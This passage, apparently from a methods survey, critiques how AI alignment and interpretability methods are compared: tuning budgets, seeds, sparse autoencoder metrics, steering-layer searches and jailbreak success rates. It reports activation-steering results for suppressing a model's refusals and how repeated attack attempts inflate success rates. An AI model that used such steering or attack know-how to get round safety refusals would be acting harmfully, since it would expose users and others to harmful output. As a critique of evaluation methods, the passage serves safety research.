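Giving every method the same number of trials does not fully solve the problem either, because methods with more settings of their own need more trials to search them equally thoroughly. *SimPER* (2025), which proposes a method with no such settings, counts one for DPO, two for SimPO and three for KTO. Trying every combination of four values per setting would take 4 runs for DPO, 16 for SimPO and 64 for KTO, even without varying the learning rate.

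Comparing methods at identical settings is attractive partly because it is cheap. Li's whole study used about 235 hours of graphics processor time, which cost around $705. The experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues took 651 days of processor time, more than 60 times as much. Li defends using defaults on the grounds that developers often do. How methods perform at their defaults is a reasonable question, but the answer applies only to methods used without tuning, and getting it requires running each method at the defaults its inventors published.

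### Do rankings change on other models and on safety tasks?

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three families of small models with six methods, including PPO, DPO and SimPO. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, SimPO came last on SmolLM3 3B and first on Llama 3.2 3B. This is weak evidence of another reversal, because only 0.35 points separated first place from last on SmolLM3. The test also has just 80 scored responses per model, and Meng and colleagues had already found that it separates methods poorly.

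ORPO cut Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen3 4B's from 7.35 to 5.41, but barely changed SmolLM3's. This difference between models is far too large to be noise, so the base model clearly mattered here. The settings may have mattered too, since ORPO was among the best methods when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned it.

These conversation and mathematics tests don't measure safety, and a method that teaches arithmetic well may not teach refusal well. Base models also differ in how much safety training they have already had. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) describes how Llama's developers filtered unsafe material from its early training data, then trained the chat version in two stages to refuse unsafe requests without refusing borderline ones. Mistral 7B Instruct's developers mention no safety training. A method therefore has much less room to improve Llama's chat version than Mistral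 7B Instruct.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) shows how much this kind of difference can affect results. It tests POET, a change to DPO that cuts both answers in a pair to the same length so that training concentrates on how they begin. This suits safety training because a refusal usually differs from a harmful answer in its first few words. After training on safety preferences, the share of safe responses was as follows.

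| Base model | DPO | DPO with POET | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.2% | 82.1% | 36.9 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.3% | 87.3% | 9.0 points |

POET performed best on both models, so the ranking did not change. But a lab that tested only Mistral would have expected four times the benefit that POET produced on Llama, and might have judged plain DPO unfit for safety training.

In Xu and colleagues' safety tests, the better method differed between base models on one metric but not on the other. They compared PPO with repeated rounds of DPO on two generations of Llama 7B. On a harm score where lower is better, DPO led on Llama 1 (−11.86 against −10.22), while PPO led on Llama 2 (−12.08 against −11.07). By the share of safe answers, DPO led on both, with 100.0 against 98.6 percent on Llama 1 and 99.9 against 99.5 percent on Llama 2. Because these rates are so close to 100 percent and the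 paper did not report variation between seeds, only repeated runs on harder prompts could establish that the base model, and not chance, changed the winner.

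## How much of a win is due to the search for good settings?

Li ran DPO and SimPO at the same $\beta$, which left SimPO badly tuned. Tuning each method separately avoids this problem, but the reported score is then the best of several tries, and the expected best rises with the number of tries even if the method stays the same. A lead can therefore come from a better method, a larger search, or a setting that scored well by chance.

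### The best of n tries

Suppose researchers draw settings at random and score the model that each one produces. The best of $n$ independent tries scores at most $v$ only if all $n$ of them do, so its probability of scoring at most $v$ is $P(V \le v)^n$, where $V$ is the score of a single try. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, use this to estimate the expected best score:

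$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big]$$

The part in brackets is the probability that the best score in $n$ tries is exactly $v$. Researchers can estimate it from the scores of a search they have already run, without extra training.

For example, four tries might score 60, 66, 70 and 80. The expected score of one try is their mean, 69. With two tries, the chance that the best is 80 is $1 - (3/4)^2 = 7/16$. The chances for 70, 66 and 60 are 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the expected best score is 73.0.

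Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate tends to be too low, because the formula can count the same try twice. Averaging the best score instead over the six pairs of different tries gives 74.3.

If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread (standard deviation) $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ scores is $\mu + \sigma e_n$, where $e_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. The next table applies this formula to two invented methods, A (mean 70, spread 2) and B (mean 68, spread 5).

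| Tries for each method | $e_n$ | Expected best of A | Expected best of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 68.0 | A by 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1 | 70.8 | A by 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 71.7 | 72.2 | B by 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.3 | 73.8 | B by 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.7 | 77.3 | B by 3.6 |

B benefits more from searching because its results vary more, but A is still the better choice for a developer who can do only one training run. Unequal searches are worse, since they can make one method look better than an identical one. If researchers gave A 20 tries and an exact copy of A only one, the version with 20 tries would score 3.7 points higher.

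Dodge and colleagues found a reversal like this in practice. They tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a small neural network that sorted film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected score in searches of up to about 10 settings, and the neural network had the higher expected score in larger searches.

A comparison with unequal search budgets is still informative if the method with the smaller search wins. As Dodge and colleagues note, giving that method more tries would not change the result. This makes AxBench's main finding more secure, because prompting won without the search over strengths that the steering methods had. But when a method wins after a larger search, the reader can't tell whether the method or the search caused the win.

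### Why the winner needs fresh data

A setting's validation score reflects both its real quality and luck, which comes from the validation examples and the random seed. The highest-scoring setting was probably lucky as well as good, and luck with the examples does not carry over to new data.

This could reverse the result for A and B. Suppose that A's spread of 2 comes entirely from real differences between settings, while B's spread of 5 combines a spread of 3 from real differences with a spread of 4 from luck (variances add, and $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$). Real differences then account for only 9/25 of B's variance, so on fresh data the winning setting keeps, on average, only 9/25 of its advantage over B's mean. After 20 tries, B's winner has an expected validation score of 77.3 but would score only about 71.4 on fresh data. A's winner would still score 73.7, so B's lead of 3.6 points in the search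 would become a deficit of more than 2 points.

Researchers therefore usually divide their data into three parts: one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final score. Scoring on separate data removes the effect of luck on the validation examples, but the winning model may also have had a lucky seed. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) describes a search over 100 settings for each text generator. The researchers then retrained the winner seven times and reported the mean and spread of the results. They found that the best result in a search had usually come from a lucky seed.

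Retraining matters less to someone who only needs one good model. Google DeepMind's probe team trained many probes with different seeds and kept the best, which makes sense because that is the probe it would use. Another lab that trains the same kind of probe once should expect an average result, so a claim about the method should be based on the average.

### Earlier disputes over image models

Researchers who build image generators ran into these problems before AI safety researchers did. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of the GAN, a generator trained to fool a second network that separates real images from generated ones. They tried 100 random settings for each version on each of four datasets, then retrained each version 50 times with its best settings for each dataset.

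Most versions could reach similar scores with enough search, and a worse version could beat a better one if it had a larger search budget. The ranking also changed with the data. On photographs of faces, the version WGAN GP had the best average score, 30.0 (lower is better), compared with 38.9 for the runner-up. On handwritten digits it was the worst of the seven, at 20.3, while the best scored 6.7. The experiments took about 6.85 years of graphics processor time, which helps explain why few groups run such comparisons.

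Versions with fewer settings had an advantage. Lucic and colleagues considered this fair because users also have to search for good settings. That is reasonable for judging which method is easiest to use well, but less so for judging how good each method can become.

The range of settings searched can matter as much as the number of tries. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated a well-known comparison of optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. The original search varied only the learning rate and left the other settings of the optimiser Adam at their defaults. Adam did worse than SGD, a simpler optimiser. When Cooper and colleagues also varied Adam's $\epsilon$ setting, the difference essentially disappeared.

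Significance tests would not have revealed this, because repeated runs measure how much the results vary at the chosen settings and give no information about settings outside the search. An honest researcher could have published either conclusion with convincing confidence intervals.

Cooper and colleagues propose drawing a conclusion only if it survives repeated searches. They ran 200 random settings for each optimiser, drew small samples from the results 10,000 times, and recorded which conclusion each draw supported. About 79 percent of the draws favoured the conclusion that SGD was no better than Adam. That is enough to accept the conclusion if the required agreement is 75 percent, but not if it is 80 percent, in which case no conclusion is drawn. The procedure protects against contradictory conclusions, but they do not promise that a surviving conclusion is true. If the search range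 leaves out one method's best settings, repeated searches can still consistently give the wrong answer.

Researchers can also search over the settings of the test itself. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three ways of explaining an image classifier's decisions by removing the pixels that each explanation ranked as important and measuring how the classifier's output changed. One of the three, LRP, came last when the pixels were replaced with random noise and first when they were blurred. Both replacements are common, so a researcher could try several and report the one that favours a new method, without tuning the method itself.

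### The layer is a setting too

Many interpretability papers fix one layer for all methods, which can favour whichever method works best at that layer. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) instead searched for a layer for each combination of steering method, base model and goal. They tried every second layer between 25 and 80 percent of the way through each model and chose among them using validation data.

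The benchmark covers five methods. DIM and ACE take the difference between average activations and remove that direction from the activations. ACE then restores a normal baseline level. Neither method has a strength setting. CAA, PCA and LAT add a direction at a whole-number strength from −3 to 3. CAA gets its direction from average differences on multiple-choice questions, while PCA and LAT use the main axis of variation in the activations or in differences between them. The table shows the layers chosen for Llama 3.1 8B, with strengths in brackets.

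| Goal | DIM | ACE | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusals | 12 | 14 | 14 (3) | 12 (1) | 8 (−1) |
| Stop contradicting a supplied text | 10 | 10 | 12 (−3) | 14 (1) | 10 (1) |
| Stop inventing facts | 10 | 24 | 16 (2) | 14 (2) | 8 (−1) |
| Reduce explicit bias | 16 | 18 | 8 (−3) | 12 (1) | 8 (1) |
| Reduce implicit bias | 20 | 12 | 16 (1) | 16 (−3) | 8 (−1) |

The search picked nearly the same layer for LAT throughout, but its choices for ACE ranged from layer 10 to layer 24. The choices also differed between base models. For suppressing refusals with CAA, the search picked layer 6 and strength −3 on Gemma 2 2B, layer 11 and strength 1 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and layer 14 and strength 3 on Llama. A comparison at one fixed layer and strength could therefore reflect little more than which method those settings happened to suit.

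Some of this variation is probably noise. Even with CAA's best settings, the models complied with only 1 to 4 percent of the 171 harmful validation prompts, or about two to seven prompts. When every setting does this poorly, a couple of prompts can change which layer scores highest. DIM succeeded on about 80 percent of the same prompts with Llama and Qwen, so its chosen layers deserve more trust.

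The size of the search does not explain why DIM and ACE did best at suppressing refusals. The search for CAA, PCA and LAT covered six non-zero strengths at every layer, and they still did worse. A wider range of strengths might have helped them, because the search most often selected magnitudes of 1 and 3, and 3 was the largest allowed.

Siu and colleagues also excluded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much, and this rule had a large effect on the results. On Llama, removing the rule raised the share of harmful validation prompts the model complied with from 6.6 to 52.4 percent with PCA and from 1.2 to 57.8 percent with LAT. On Gemma, no DIM setting met the rule, so ACE had the best score, 54.2 percent. Without the rule, DIM scored 72.3 percent and ACE 56.6 percent.

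Two labs could run the same methods on the same data and still disagree about whether PCA can suppress refusals if only one of them excludes settings with large side effects. Siu and colleagues found that removing this exclusion often more than doubled unintended changes in other behaviour, which is a good reason to keep it. If a paper reports only the winning score, readers can't tell whether such settings were excluded.

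### How much of a full sweep a cheap rule recovers

Searching every layer takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a rule for steering with difference in means. It uses the activations that researchers have already collected to build the steering direction. The rule measures the position of each training example along that direction and computes

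$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the examples with and without the behaviour, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their spreads. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both spreads are 0.5, then $d'$ is 4. A high $d'$ means the two groups separate cleanly at that layer, which suggests the layer may be a good place to steer.

Hundia and colleagues tested steering on five behaviours, such as flattery and a preference for quick rewards, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B. A full sweep tried five strengths at each of 22 layers, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Two shortcuts tried the same strengths at fewer layers. Using only the layer with the highest $d'$ took five runs, and using the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15. The table shows how much of the full sweep's improvement over the unsteered model each shortcut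 recovered, as a median across combinations of model and behaviour.

| Type of test | Source of the steering direction | Top layer, 5 runs | Top three layers, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended | Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended | Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended | Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

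Taking the best of the top three layers sometimes fell far short of the full sweep, which the medians don't show. With directions from the last token of the response, this shortcut scored 0.60 on Qwen for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, while the full sweep reached 0.93. The shortcut also fell far short on Qwen for hallucination and flattery. Averaging over the response worked better overall, but the shortcut still scored only 0.50 for survival instinct on Llama, against 0.76 for the full sweep. With directions from the last token before the response, it scored 0.60 for hallucination on Llama, while the full sweep reached 0.97. A lab that relied on the shortcut in these cases would have greatly underrated steering.

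The tests were also small, with 50 questions for each multiple-choice behaviour and 32 prompts for each open-ended one. A score of 80 percent on 50 questions has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 points either way. In the multiple-choice tests, the median gap between the top three layers and the full sweep was 0.02, or one question. The full sweep also chose among 110 settings using only 50 validation questions, so it may not have found the best one. The shortcut may therefore recover a smaller share of the gain from a perfect search than it does of the gain from the full sweep.

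Hundia and colleagues tested the rule only with difference in means. In a comparison with SAEs, using it would cut the difference-in-means search to 15 runs, while SAEs might still need a full sweep. Both methods could find a good layer, but after very different numbers of runs.

### What counts towards an equal budget?

Researchers can give two methods the same number of tries at finding good settings or the same computing time, and this choice can change which method wins. In the film review test by Dodge and colleagues, one try took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the neural network, so logistic regression could make 250 tries in the 390 seconds the network needed for ten. Computing time is also an imperfect measure here, because the network ran on a graphics processor and logistic regression on an ordinary one.

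When methods take more compute, the best one can change more than once as search time increases. Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words for another film review classifier. With less than two hours of search, the simplest representation was best. With about six hours to a day, it was better to use unchanged representations from a pretrained language model. With ten days, it was better to retrain that model as well.

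Compute is harder to account for with SAEs because they use most of it before the comparison begins. In an invented example, training an SAE takes 1,000 GPU hours, and finding a feature and tuning its strength then takes one hour per concept. A direction learned from labelled examples needs no initial training, but producing the examples and searching layers and strengths takes three hours per concept.

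| What the budget includes | SAE | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| Work on one new concept | 1 | 3 |
| All work, for one concept | 1,001 | 3 |
| All work, for 1,000 concepts | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The SAE takes fewer total hours than the learned direction after 500 concepts. A lab that downloads a public SAE might reasonably count only the first row, but a lab that has to train one for a private model also has to count the initial 1,000 hours. If researchers tested only one concept and gave both methods the same total budget, that budget would allow more than 300 full searches for the learned direction.

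The cost of training one sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't include the search for good training settings. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested three SAE designs, four levels of sparsity and six strengths of a penalty on large weights. Trying every combination once would mean training 72 SAEs. They used Pythia 70M, a very small language model, but the same search on a commercial model would be a major expense.

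The penalty appeared to double how often features steered successfully, from 6.3 to 13.0 percent of tests. But 115 of the 300 features sampled from the SAE with the penalty had no valid description, so Jedryszek and Crook left them out. If we count those features as failures, the rate falls to 8.0 percent, and the difference from 6.3 percent could easily be chance. A user who needs a feature with a description would probably want the 13.0 percent figure, while someone who picks features without checking their descriptions would want the 8.0 percent figure.

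The compute needed to run a method adds up for as long as the method is in use. Prompting makes the model process extra tokens with every request, and OpenAI's prompted probes need an extra run of the model for every text. Adding a direction to the activations takes very little compute. A method that takes a long search to tune can therefore use less compute overall for a busy chatbot, but not for a researcher who will use it a few hundred times.

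Experience is the hardest part of the search effort to measure, because researchers who have used a method for years know which settings are hopeless and leave them out. Dodge and colleagues argue that there may be no simple way to make comparisons fair despite this, so authors should at least report what they did. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language technology conference, 74 percent gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10 percent reported how many settings had been tried and 8 percent gave the range searched.

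### How many seeds does a 2-point difference need?

After the search, researchers still have to find out whether the difference between the chosen settings is larger than the variation between seeds. Suppose both methods have a spread of $s$ points across seeds and the real difference between them is $\delta$ points. Each method then needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

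runs. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If the spread is 2 points and the difference is 2 points, each method needs about 16 runs. With a spread of 5 points, it needs almost 100. Five runs per method would detect a real 2-point difference less than a third of the time when the spread is 2.

SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO in Li's strict test at 7B came from one effective run per method. Two of Li's corrected DPO runs at 3B differed by 4 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Two runs give only a very rough estimate, and the standard deviation may differ at 7B. If it were the same, Li would have needed just over 30 runs per method to test that lead reliably.

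More seeds do not make up for a small test set. To distinguish 80 percent from 82 percent with the same reliability, researchers need about 6,000 test prompts per method, even if results do not vary between seeds. They need fewer when they test both methods on the same prompts and the methods usually succeed or fail on the same ones, because they can then compare the methods prompt by prompt.

For SAEs, researchers also have to decide which seed to vary. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on the same activations with three different seeds and looked for features that matched closely across all three. Without the penalty, fewer than 2 percent of the active features matched. The penalty raised the share to about 35 percent, but it left only about a tenth of the features active in the SAE they used for steering. They suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would have learned similar features.

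Many comparisons use one public SAE and calculate their margins of error across concepts or prompts, so those margins don't include how much the score might change with another SAE trained the same way. That variation may be small, because features that differ between SAEs could still steer equally well on average. Measuring it would require training several SAEs and repeating the whole comparison with each one, which would take many times more compute than rerunning a prompt or fitting a new linear probe.

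## When do two metrics for the same method measure different things?

Running a comparison with more seeds makes its scores more precise, but does not show that they measure the right thing. Social scientists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Comparison requires valid measurement* with a medical example. Suppose researchers compare the share of patients alive after three years on an old treatment with the share alive after two years on a new one. Both figures are survival rates, and a large trial could measure each precisely, but comparing them would not show which treatment is better.

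Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a comparison of two scores is sound if the quantities behind the scores are comparable and each score measures its quantity accurately. The medical example fails the first condition. Comparisons of safety methods often fail one condition, and sometimes both.

### Which sparse autoencoder design is best?

In 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proposed a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) design and compared it with older ones mainly by reconstruction error at fixed sparsity. Researchers train several SAEs of each design, with different numbers of features active per token, and plot each SAE's error in rebuilding the activations against that number. They compare designs at the same sparsity because any SAE can rebuild activations better when it uses more features.

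*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ largest features. TopK had lower error than the standard ReLU design and about the same error as Gated SAEs, which use a separate step to decide which features are on. A month later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) reported that DeepMind's JumpReLU design, which learns a threshold for each feature, matched or slightly beat TopK and consistently beat Gated SAEs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B.

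The labs measured slightly different things. OpenAI's main comparison used the squared difference between real and rebuilt activations. DeepMind's used the increase in the language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, when rebuilt activations replaced the real ones. An SAE could rebuild most of the activations closely and still lose a small part that matters a lot for prediction.

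The scale used to report a loss can also affect how large the loss seems. A common scale sets the original model at 100 percent and a model with the layer's activations replaced by zeros at 0 percent. For example, an SAE scores 98 percent if the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 12.0 with zeros and 2.2 with the SAE. OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2 percent on this scale. But Gao and colleagues also calculated that GPT-4 with this SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Both figures describe the same loss, so they would rank any two SAEs for GPT-4 in the same order. But two readers who each saw only one of the figures could disagree about whether the SAE is good enough to use.

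Gao and colleagues also point out that reconstruction at fixed sparsity stops being a useful metric in the extreme case. A sparse autoencoder with unlimited features could have a separate feature for every possible list of activations. It would then reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, but researchers would learn nothing from it about how the model works.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in realistic SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. Their main results come from SAEs with about 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With fewer than 100 features active per token, the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time, ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, it scored best on five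 of the eight metrics.

Two metrics can measure different things because of a fault in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has features for "mammal" and "pig", and the word "pig" activates both. If the "pig" feature came to encode the information about mammals too, the "mammal" feature could stay off whenever the text is about pigs. The SAE would then reconstruct the activations just as well with fewer active features, which would improve its score on the usual measure. But a researcher who used the "mammal" feature to detect mammals would miss every pig.

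The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs also depends on the base model. With Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the advantage disappeared on one of the five metrics, spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the small model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six SAEBench metrics, including one added after the benchmark was published, and casts doubt on some of them. Chanin also helped write SAEBench. The table shows the audit's results alongside Matryoshka's.

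| Metric | What it tests | Matryoshka in SAEBench | Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Whether rebuilt activations can replace real ones | Fifth of seven | Squared error separates SAEs most clearly |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features can detect a labelled concept | Best | A version with 113 datasets is the most reliable metric |
| Absorption | Whether a feature stays off where it should be on | Best | Not audited |
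| RAVEL | Whether changing one fact leaves related facts alone | Best | One of its scores is fairly reliable |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features removes a classifier's bias | Best | Fails basic checks |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's features spares other concepts | Best | Fails basic checks |

To test the metrics against a known answer, Chanin built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and a perfect SAE containing the 4,096 most common of them. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. Scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true quality when the test deleted 10 features, but −0.64 when it deleted 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score lower. On a real language model, both failing metrics fell during training when the test deleted 500 features, which would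 imply that training makes an SAE worse.

Two of Matryoshka's five wins are therefore weak evidence. The other three are more credible, though sparse probing in SAEBench used only five datasets and gave the designs similar scores. Squared error is the easiest metric to measure precisely, which may help explain why labs relied on it, but in this case it is also one of the least informative about whether an SAE is useful.

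### What does an average interpretability score describe?

Developers also want SAE features that people can understand. In the usual automated test, a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. The SAE's interpretability score is the average score over a random sample of features.

Smith and colleagues, the DeepMind team that tested SAE probes, argue that this average can mislead because it counts a feature that is almost never active as much as one that is active all the time. If $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active, and $M$ is the number of features, the two possible averages are

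$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Their extreme example is an SAE in which most features each respond to one pair of words, while a small group of dense, meaningless features reconstructs the activations. Suppose 96,000 features respond to word pairs, score 1 and are each active on one token in 100,000. Another 4,000 score 0 and are each active on half of all tokens. The uniform average is 0.96, but the average weighted by how often each feature is active is below 0.001. Someone could therefore understand nearly all the features picked at random from the list but almost none of those active on a real sentence.

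The choice of average affected DeepMind's own comparison. The team had changed the training of JumpReLU SAEs to discourage features that are active very often. The uniform average showed no clear pattern, with the JumpReLU versions slightly behind TopK and Gated. The modified SAEs tended to beat standard JumpReLU on the weighted average, although Gated SAEs seemed best when few features were active per token. Smith and colleagues were still unsure that the change was an improvement, because it might split one meaningless feature into several less frequent ones that are just as meaningless, or remove frequent features that have a meaning nobody has yet worked out.

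In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 405 features without knowing which design each came from. The raters found JumpReLU, TopK and Gated features similarly easy to interpret. But JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features that were active on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Such features made up less than 0.06 percent of each SAE's features, at most about 80 of 131,000, so a random sample of 135 features per design would probably contain none of them. Yet 80 such features would account for at least eight of the active features on an average token. The study supports the claim that typical features are equally interpretable, but it provides little evidence about the features a user would meet most often.

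An SAE's interpretability only partly predicts how useful it is for steering a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by interpretability and by how well they steered, which they scored with AxBench's harmonic mean of three ratings. Kendall's coefficient for the two rankings, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was therefore better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

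The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token. At about 520 it was −0.22, but each of these groups had only 15 SAEs, so the negative figure could easily be chance. A weak link fits the earlier finding by Arad and colleagues that many features with clear descriptions steer poorly. The real link may be even weaker, because both tests appear to rely on automatic descriptions of features, and a wrong description could lower both scores at once. Each SAE also had to steer towards concepts drawn from its own features, so some SAEs may have had easier concepts.

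Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. They report that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanished among these features, with a coefficient of −0.069. But they calculated this coefficient using the percentage gain in steering score from selecting features, instead of the score itself. If one SAE improves from 0.20 to 0.30 and another from 0.10 to 0.20, the first steers better both before and after selection, but the second has twice the percentage gain. More interpretable SAEs could therefore still steer better after selection, even though they did not gain more from it. To test whether the correlation vanished, they would have to correlate interpretability with the steering scores after selection.

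### When can attack success rates be compared?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and testers look for ways around the refusals. The testers usually report an attack success rate, which they use to compare models and methods of attack. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, this rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which the tester succeeded, though its name suggests the share of attempts that succeed. They add that studies differ in how many attempts they allow for each request.

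In one published comparison on a Llama 2 model, a new method had a success rate of 89 percent and an established one had 31 percent. The new method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the established one had a single answer. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

The difference in attempts alone could therefore produce a gap of this size. The new method may still be better, but these figures don't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a large study that allowed each method about 50 attempts but allowed the baseline of unmodified requests only one. When they gave unmodified requests 50 attempts on another Llama 2 model, 83 percent succeeded, close to the 88 percent for the best method in the large study. The two figures come from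 different judges, so they are only roughly comparable.

Giving every model the same number of attempts makes a comparison fairer, but the ranking may depend on that number. Suppose model X always complies with 20 percent of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model Y has a 5 percent chance of complying with any request on each attempt. X complies with more requests when each is tried once, but if each is tried ten times and the attempts are independent, Y complies at least once with about 40 percent of requests while X stays at 20 percent.

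| Attempts per request | Model X | Model Y | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | Y |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | X |
| 50 | 20% | 92% | X |

Y is safer against a person who asks once and gives up, and X is safer against someone who keeps trying. A developer should therefore decide which kind of person it is more worried about before it compares the models.

The requests also have to be harmful for the test to measure safety. The large study used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, and models complied with 31 to 52 percent of them without any attack. Some were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would clearly break it in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten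 would appear very unsafe on this test, even though refusing them all might just be unhelpful.

Finally, a judge, usually another AI model, has to decide whether each answer is harmful. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge catches a share $t$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the expected reported rate is

$$R = t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful answers 50 percent of the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each model's answers. The judge catches 76 percent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones, so the reported rate is 46 percent. For the second model, the judge catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, so the reported rate is 60 percent. The judge's overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, and more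 test prompts would only make the false difference look more certain.

If researchers know both error rates for each model, they can correct the result with $\alpha = (R - f)/(t - f)$, which gives 50 percent for both models here. Finding those rates requires people to check a sample of answers from every model. Chouldechova and colleagues say that studies rarely report such checks, although earlier researchers had noticed that judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

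### How the test changes the explanation

Researchers who explain individual predictions have known for longer than circuit researchers that the choice of test can determine which method ranks best. In a study by Wickstrøm and colleagues, for example, one method of explaining an image classifier ranked first or last depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. Circuit researchers must similarly choose what to substitute for the activations outside a circuit when they test whether it accounts for a behaviour. They then check whether the behaviour survives, and the test's score is called faithfulness.

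*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit is supposed to explain how the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers measured how strongly the model favoured the right name over the wrong one, and found that the circuit alone kept 87 percent of this preference. When Miller and colleagues varied details of the test, some versions gave scores above 100 percent and others gave scores below 0, which would mean the circuit favoured "John".

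The result even depended on whether the points were averaged before or after being converted to percentages. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, and the circuit favours it by 3 and 2. Averaging the points first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent.

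Some of these choices change the task the circuit has to perform. All the test sentences should be completed with a name. If researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences, they preserve the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to choose the right one. If they use zeros, they remove that information, so the circuit also has to work out that a name is needed. Miller and colleagues argue that neither test is simply correct, so nobody can say which circuit is best without also saying how they tested it.

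In tiny models built from known programs, three automatic search methods had appeared to miss parts of the true circuits. The searches replaced activations with ones from other prompts, but the list of correct parts assumed replacement with zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

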